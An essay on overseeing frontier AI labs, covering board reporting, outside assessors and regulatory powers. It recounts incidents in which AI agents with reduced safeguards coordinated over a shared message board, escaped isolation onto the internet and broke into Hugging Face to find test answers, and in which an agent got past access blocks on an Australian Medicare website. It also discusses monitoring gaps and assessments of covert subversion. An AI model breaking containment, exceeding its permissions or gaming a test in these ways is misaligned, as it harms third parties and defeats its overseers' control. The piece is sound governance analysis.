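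Auditors can also miss violations that are clustered. Suppose there are 100,000 runs in 1,000 batches of 100, and every run in ten of the batches breaks the rule while no other run does. The overall share is still 1%, and auditors who draw 300 separate runs from the full list still have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. But if they save time by reading all 300 runs in three batches, their chance drops to about 3%. An audit can just as easily miss violations clustered in time, because a clean sample from April doesn't show what agents will do in July.

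In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and their violations were highly clustered. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 directly attacked the company, according to METR's figures in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents passed on their discoveries, so one agent's violation made others more likely. The trouble was also concentrated in the hardest tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

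An auditor who knew this in advance would have sampled the unsolved tasks much more heavily. But sampling is better suited to routine questions, such as whether staff answered alerts on time or got approval before starting a run. It is the wrong way to look for conduct that could do serious damage the first time it happens, because the lab needs to catch every instance.

### The Hugging Face attack, date by date

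The agents had reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they used a shared software service to post messages to each other, got onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems to look for answers to the test.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI, and the alert of 27 June comes from Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The last three columns show what each party could have known on those dates, which may be more than they knew.

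| Date in 2026 | What happened | Lab leader | Board | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The team's observations, if he asked or someone told him | Only what managers passed on | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to the message board; they let the test continue | The alert and the decision | Only what managers passed on | Nothing |
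| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The incident, but not its full meaning | The incident, if managers reported it | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Logs that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not reading | Nothing, unless staff searched the logs | Hugging Face's logs recorded an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public account | The public account | That an AI agent had attacked, but not whose |
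| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it linked them to the attack | OpenAI's role | OpenAI's role, once managers reported it | Nothing new until OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Early findings | Briefings on new controls | OpenAI's role, but not the missed warnings |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report | The full report | The full report | The missed warnings |

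OpenAI identified its agents as the attacker four days after the victim, Hugging Face, went public. It learned of its role partly by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

Before the attack, different people at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening. One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Their staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. *When something goes wrong it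 is often the case that someone knew* (2025), an article by a British advisory body, found a similar pattern in public inquiries, including those into the Grenfell Tower fire and the Post Office scandal.

A better report to the board would probably not have prevented this attack, since the break-in came only six days after the security incident was opened. The people on call needed the history of earlier sightings and clear instructions to stop the test. An audit earlier in the year might have done more. OpenAI already had programs that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. An auditor could have found that gap by asking for a list of all unmonitored agent runs.

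OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they had an easier task than they would have had in July.

Outsiders still have to take much of the earlier history on trust. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore does not test OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. OpenAI's wording also varies. Its technical report, which Axios quotes, concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says "should have".

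It is not clear when Altman or the directors heard about the earlier warnings. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls and their effects. These briefings told the committee what managers were doing about the problem, but a committee also needs to know who had seen the problem earlier and what they decided.

### The Medicare portal

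A second incident took much longer to become public. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than public models was researching medical spending. It got past blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

The following dates come from press reports and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that the government released in November.

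| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent got into the website | Anyone at OpenAI who read that run's log |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | OpenAI's leader and board, if they asked or someone told them |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | The agency, but nobody there had read the email |
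| 11 September | Agency staff found the email | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the website offline | More agency executives and Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| 17–19 September | Officials briefed the responsible minister's advisers, and later the prime minister's office | Senior ministers and the country's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

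Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. For about the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so better monitoring might have helped. For the other 29, it had the incident on record but did not tell the victim, which was a matter of judgment. A leader or board with access to the incident log could have questioned that judgment from 12 August.

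OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to tell people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on the Guardian's coverage, he admitted that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and that this was not enough.

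The government was slow too. Its staff read the inbox once a day, rated the incident's impact "low", and took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. A victim needs more time than the company because it has to verify a strange email, which is another reason for the company to write early and to someone senior.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts investigation before disclosure. Staff assess a possible safety incident, notify "appropriate internal teams", investigate, and then report to the authorities if the law requires it. The section on incidents sets no deadline for telling the board. On 16 September, after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misconduct by its models, with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI puts cases affecting other organisations on a slower track for security reasons.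 Security is a fair reason to keep technical details from the public, but not to keep the incident from directors.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and has since expanded the search. By October it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Few auditors could afford such a search, but a lab can monitor new runs as they happen and keep the records for later review. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A lab that routinely deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the records for most of that period.

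### What the board should receive unedited

Directors don't need every log, but some records should reach them as staff wrote them:

- The incident log, including near misses and alerts on which staff took no action. Each entry should give the time of the first sign, the person who decided what to do, and whether the work continued.
- Overdue fixes, with the original deadline, every extension and the name of the manager who accepted the delay.
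- Dissenting assessments, in full, from anyone who tested or reviewed a model and disagreed with the recommendation.
- Audit findings that managers have disputed or not answered, with the number of days since the auditors reported them.

Managers should be free to reply, since an alarming entry may have an ordinary explanation, but they should not be able to delay or reword the original. At OpenAI in early July, such a log would have shown the May sighting, the June alert and the outage together. A director could then have asked whether the three were connected, even if they did not understand the technical details.

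Staff may write less candidly in the log if they know that directors will read it, and the company's lawyers may worry about who else will read it later. Some entries will also contain details that would help an attacker. Security staff should remove these details before the log leaves the building, and note that they have done so.

The biggest practical problem is volume, because a large lab could produce thousands of entries in a quarter. The head of audit can write a short guide to the most important ones, but would then also be selecting what directors read. Directors can guard against this by picking a few original entries at random at each meeting and comparing them with the guide.

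A director can also test how quickly news of a problem reaches the board by choosing a closed incident and asking for five dates: when the first sign appeared, when a person noticed it, when someone able to stop the work heard, when the leader heard, and when the board heard. A long delay before anyone noticed calls for better monitoring. Long delays after that usually mean staff did not know whom to tell, or did not want to tell them.

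The answers may also show that somebody is filtering the facts. Warning signs include severity ratings that fall between the first draft and the final report, a communications team that approves the log before directors see it, and a head of audit who leaves soon after a critical finding. If the directors learned about the incident from the news, they should ask to see every other incident that staff recorded that month.

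## Bringing in outside assessors

Directors who suspect that managers are filtering the facts can ask an outsider to investigate. Outside assessors bring specialist skills and may be able to publish their findings, which internal auditors rarely do. But the lab has to give them access, and the terms of that access determine how far anyone should rely on their conclusions.

### The terms that decide independence

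A lab that chooses and pays its own assessor can pick a lenient one or decline to renew a strict one's contract. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, imagines an auditor with an unfavourable report wondering, "Is my business going to dry up?" Refusing payment solves only part of this problem, because the lab can still withdraw the assessor's access.

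Access varies a great deal. Assessors can use the same service as customers to measure how a finished model behaves. To find out why it behaves that way, they need training data, earlier versions of the model and the company's monitoring records. They also need to talk to staff, who know which records to ask for and what nobody wrote down. Those conversations are less useful if a manager decides who may take part.

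Whoever sets an outside assessor's questions can steer the findings without interfering in the assessor's work. If a lab asks only whether a model can write malicious software, the assessor may answer correctly and never learn that nobody monitored the model during training.

The contract should also specify who can remove material from the report, on what grounds, and whether the assessor may tell readers that something is missing. Finally, the assessor may have other business with the lab. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

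### Four arrangements compared

METR and Redwood Research carried out two investigations at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, one into the Hugging Face attack and one into the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI's embedded assessments and Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture followed in the autumn. For the two autumn programmes, the table gives the announced terms, which may differ from what assessors get in practice.

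| Term | Hugging Face investigation, August | Monitoring review, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI's embedded assessments, from 16 November | Anthropic and Accenture, from 18 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | OpenAI enlisted the assessors; METR took no payment | METR and Redwood, by agreement with OpenAI; METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR | Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it |
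| Access | Six days on site; AI agents did much of the analysis | Code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort | Selected models, data and monitoring records; no internal messages | Comparable to an employee's |
| Interviews | An OpenAI researcher served as technical contact | Some technical staff | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI has approved | Direct contact with employees |
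| Questions | OpenAI limited the period to 7–13 July | How well OpenAI monitored its agents | Vary; METR sets its own priorities within one training run | Model behaviour and safeguards |
| Publication | A public report | A 61-page private report and a broad public summary, with redactions they could not disclose | OpenAI can redact confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | No agreed standard |
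| Other business | METR had tested OpenAI's models before | The same two groups investigated the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the four | A joint business group; Accenture is a major customer |

None of the four arrangements is fully independent. The summer investigations had fewer financial conflicts of interest, but their staff had little time. Accenture has plenty of staff, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

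### What the summer investigations could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even if all three attended every day, they had only 18 person-days on site to understand the conduct of about 1,200 agents.

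They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are trying to do.

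Three people could not have read all the material, so using AI was reasonable, and admitting its weaknesses helps readers judge the result. However, readers can trust a finding more when it quotes the agents' original messages than when it rests on an AI summary of thousands of them. In future investigations, assessors could check a random sample of the summaries by hand and publish the error rate. If 20 of 200 summaries were wrong, readers would know to treat the unchecked ones with caution.

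The monitoring review was narrower but deeper. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could study OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

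OpenAI received the full report, and the public got a summary on 22 October. OpenAI had good reason to withhold some details, which could help an agent or an attacker avoid the monitors. But METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The summary was also three months out of date when it appeared, because the groups had assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

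For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This makes it easier to compare labs and covers models that stay inside the company.

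METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, was also unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The summary includes a warning that it covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and does not assess whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals. A customer who read only "METR assessed Opus 5.5" could easily assume that METR had assessed this too.

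### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on all frontier labs to give embedded assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The assessors would check whether labs were keeping their safety commitments, report incidents and examine models' alignment. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

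The White House accord that the companies signed on 29 September was much weaker. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on 16 November, it presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

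OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different job:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
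- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring again.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to judge a model's alignment after training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

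Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it is closer to technical support than to oversight. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though an assessor that might later sell itself to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

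METR's assignment comes closest to an open investigation, because METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outsiders should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

### What an employee could do that an assessor can't

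Apollo's researchers can't question OpenAI's staff as freely as a fellow employee can, because they first need to know whether OpenAI has approved the person. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches the researchers, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it hard for a worried employee to speak to them in confidence. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

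Sydney Von Arx's complaint that assessors can't read internal messages is serious. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, those messages might have revealed that several teams had noticed parts of the problem. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. These grounds are broad, and intellectual property could cover most of what a lab does.

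The rules on publication are more permissive, but they require extra steps. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can try to verify the claim independently from logs, or it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

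The engineer might have been mistaken, so it makes sense to require confirmation. But the company whose conduct is in question may be the only one able to provide it. Apollo's right to report a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer, because readers would wonder what it had declined to confirm.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge them. It will also list the questions it could not assess. These rights make its reports easier to interpret than the summary of the monitoring review, even if OpenAI redacts just as much.

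### The dispute over the November terms

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees and aren't simply hired to do a specific job. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies committing, but the magazine's account of the restrictions is based largely on the companies' own announcements.

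OpenAI cited the lack of standards and also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that there is no standard, and this is the first phase of a voluntary programme. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, praises its choice of assessors. But Altman had already offered a rough standard by comparing assessors with employees, and the November terms do not meet it. The company could publish a list of where the terms fall short of that standard, with a reason for each difference and a date for reviewing it.

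Nobody can yet judge the programme by its results, because by early December none of the four assessors seemed to have published a report from it. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. The closest thing so far is METR's report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. NPR recounts that it prompted calls for new regulation, so an outside assessment can at least influence public debate.

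### Secrecy

AI companies worry that assessors could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. The risk is real, because METR works with several competing labs and its researchers could easily find jobs at any of them. A researcher might need only a short conversation to explain a method that took years to develop.

Labs already run this risk with their own employees, who also change jobs. They manage it with confidentiality agreements and limits on who can see what, and could use similar measures for assessors. During the monitoring review, METR and Redwood used devices that never left OpenAI's premises. This protects files, but it can't stop someone from remembering an idea, so a cooling-off period before an assessor joins a competitor would also help.

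An outside assessor can also test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops audits of AI companies, tried this with Google's Gemini. AVERI wanted to keep its test questions from Google, and Google wanted to keep the model's weights from AVERI. Both approved the test code, and the hardware proved that it was running that code. The encrypted questions and the weights then entered a protected part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

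MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this test and notes that AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score. A lab that can't see the questions can't train a model to answer them well, which removes one common objection to safety tests. But the method works only for questions that someone can put to a model, so an assessor who wants to know why managers ignored an alert still has to interview those managers.

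### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic promised Accenture more access than OpenAI promised its assessors. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded assessors will observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

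The problem is that Accenture also does business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with the firm the previous December, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its family of models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

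On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded assessors. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier labs should not own or govern assessors, assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the labs, and payment should not depend on what the assessors find. The letter does not forbid a lab from paying for the work, so Anthropic's direct funding could satisfy it, but Accenture's consulting business appears to break the second condition.

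Using a large firm has some advantages. Accenture can hire quickly, and it could survive the loss of Anthropic's assessment fees more easily than a small nonprofit could. It also does not depend entirely on Claude, since it signed a commercial partnership with OpenAI that December, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports. But a damaging report about Claude could embarrass Accenture in front of the clients it recommends Claude to. Before relying on Faculty's findings, Anthropic's directors should ask whether Faculty's managers earn anything from Accenture's sales of Claude services, and whether anyone in that business can see a report before the directors do.

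Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent assessment and that, in the long term, the money should come from "pooled or government sources". It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, in which the nonprofits would use their own funds.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence for pooled funding comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

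The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

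Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that many of the false reports came from bad incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

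The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants the researchers measured. If plants' pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Much of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment, for example, might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The 80% figure is therefore not evidence that pooled funding works on its own.

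### How much of this applies to AI

AI labs and assessors have much the same conflict of interest as the plants and auditors in Gujarat had. Labs could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could use it to pay assessors. No lab could then punish a strict assessor by cutting its fee. This would require an agreement among companies or a law, but no advance in the science of testing.

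Repeat checks would also be useful. If a second team rechecks a random fifth of an assessor's findings, it has a 20% chance of catching a single false finding, but with five false findings the chance of catching at least one is 67%. That risk might deter an assessor that cares about its reputation from reporting false findings. The second team would need access too, so labs would have to let in more people.

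Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a market of auditors who could do roughly the same job. There are only a few frontier labs, and few groups know how to search a large training run for signs of deception. Choosing at random among three qualified groups is still better than letting the lab choose, but random assignment is worse if it sends an unqualified assessor to the most dangerous model.

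Unlike factory auditors, AI assessors often have no instrument to measure with and no legal limit to measure against, and their test results may not carry over to real use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as assessors move from testing a single model to testing many agents working together. Two honest teams could therefore reach different conclusions, and a recheck would not always show which was wrong.

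Most importantly, Gujarat's plants had to accept the audits, and a regulator with legal powers read the results. A lab that volunteers for assessment can withdraw if it dislikes the assessor. If it stays and receives a damning report, it may lose customers, but it can carry on as before unless the law requires it to change. Without a regulator able to act on them, truthful reports might not have reduced pollution in Gujarat either.

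### Too few assessors

METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That is a lot for a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, but Anthropic would take in as much revenue in about nine hours at its third-quarter rate. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific tests of AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC.

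METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR is short of researchers, not money. It has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, but it competes for staff with labs that can also offer shares. If every frontier lab wanted a six-person team like Apollo's all year, the existing groups would struggle to supply them.

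The shortage makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares they can't yet sell. Someone who left Anthropic to join an assessor in November 2026, for instance, might have to hold most of their shares until the following May. They could avoid work on Anthropic until then, but a small organisation may have nobody else with the right skills.

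METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule does not fully answer this criticism because it does not cover investors or friendships. But the same criticism would apply to much of the field, and an assessor with no connections to the industry might not understand what it was assessing. Assessors should publish their donors and their staff's shareholdings, and keep anyone with a direct interest away from the work.

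Industries have solved similar problems before. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This was the origin of the TÜV inspection organisations. The businesses that needed inspections founded the inspector, but no single owner controlled it. Because it also insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to find faults. An insurer of AI companies could have a similar incentive, although nobody knows how to price the worst accidents.

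### Levels of assurance

An "independent assessment" could mean an afternoon of testing or a year inside the lab. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at AVERI, propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such assessments. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which auditors have to take some of the company's information on trust. The highest is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

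The summer investigations at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom of this scale. Apollo has more time and wider access for its assessment, but it can't rule out deception while OpenAI approves the people Apollo interviews. The two highest levels remain a research goal because the methods they need for verifying records don't yet exist.

When hiring an assessor, a director can ask which level the work will reach and what reaching the next would take. The board, or a committee without the chief executive, should sign the contract and receive the first draft. If the chief executive can end the contract, the assessor has the same problem that auditors in Gujarat had under the old rules. It would also help to agree on the full fee in advance and pay it even if the lab stops the work early.

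The board should read the limitations section of the assessors' report as carefully as the findings. A report that lists no unanswered questions should worry the board, because even METR and Redwood, with six days on site, had to qualify much of what they found. Directors should ask the assessors privately which requests the company refused and how long it took to grant the others. They should also find out whether the assessors met anyone who disagreed with management, and who arranged the meeting.

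## Using laws, investigators and courts

A lab can ignore a damning report from an outside assessor unless someone with legal power acts on it. Governments can make a company disclose information or submit to outside checks, compel evidence, punish a breach, or stop an activity. Few laws grant all of these powers, so officials should find out before an emergency which law grants the one they would need.

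| Power | Law or body | Who it covers | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 calculations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | A new model, a revised safety framework or a serious incident | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Disclosure | New York's RAISE Act | Similar large developers | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
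| Outside checks | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Putting the model on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Evidence | The EU's AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models | A formal request | The same | August 2026 |
| Evidence | California's attorney general; the Federal Trade Commission | Most businesses | A subpoena or similar demand | A court order to comply | Long-standing |
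| Punishment | California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | $2,500 per violation | Long-standing |
| Stopping | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | A breach or a serious systemic risk | Withdrawal of the model from the market | August 2026 |
| Stopping | California's courts | Any defendant | An unfair practice or a public nuisance | Contempt of court for disobeying an order | Long-standing |

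### Disclosure in California and New York

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This duty is less visible than the others but may be the most useful to an overseer. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

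Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack, the best-known case so far, injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the attack met neither description.

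The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that were previously voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training at a stated test score.

New York's RAISE Act will create a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither that law nor California's SB 53 requires developers to hire an outside auditor, though SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

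### Europe's wider powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an assessor needs to know when each model came out.

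The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the law. The Code's safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company searches and can't find anyone qualified. Because evaluators are scarce, companies could often use the second exception as an excuse.

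The Code also gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A signatory that took that long to report a serious breach would miss the Code's deadline by more than three weeks.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, usually starts by asking questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing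 Act*, covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

The Commission can then demand changes or take the model off the market. It can also fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out. Without these fines, a lab could find it cheaper to obstruct an investigation than to admit to a breach.

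### Whether the European rules cover testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have become the first test of these powers. Both had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

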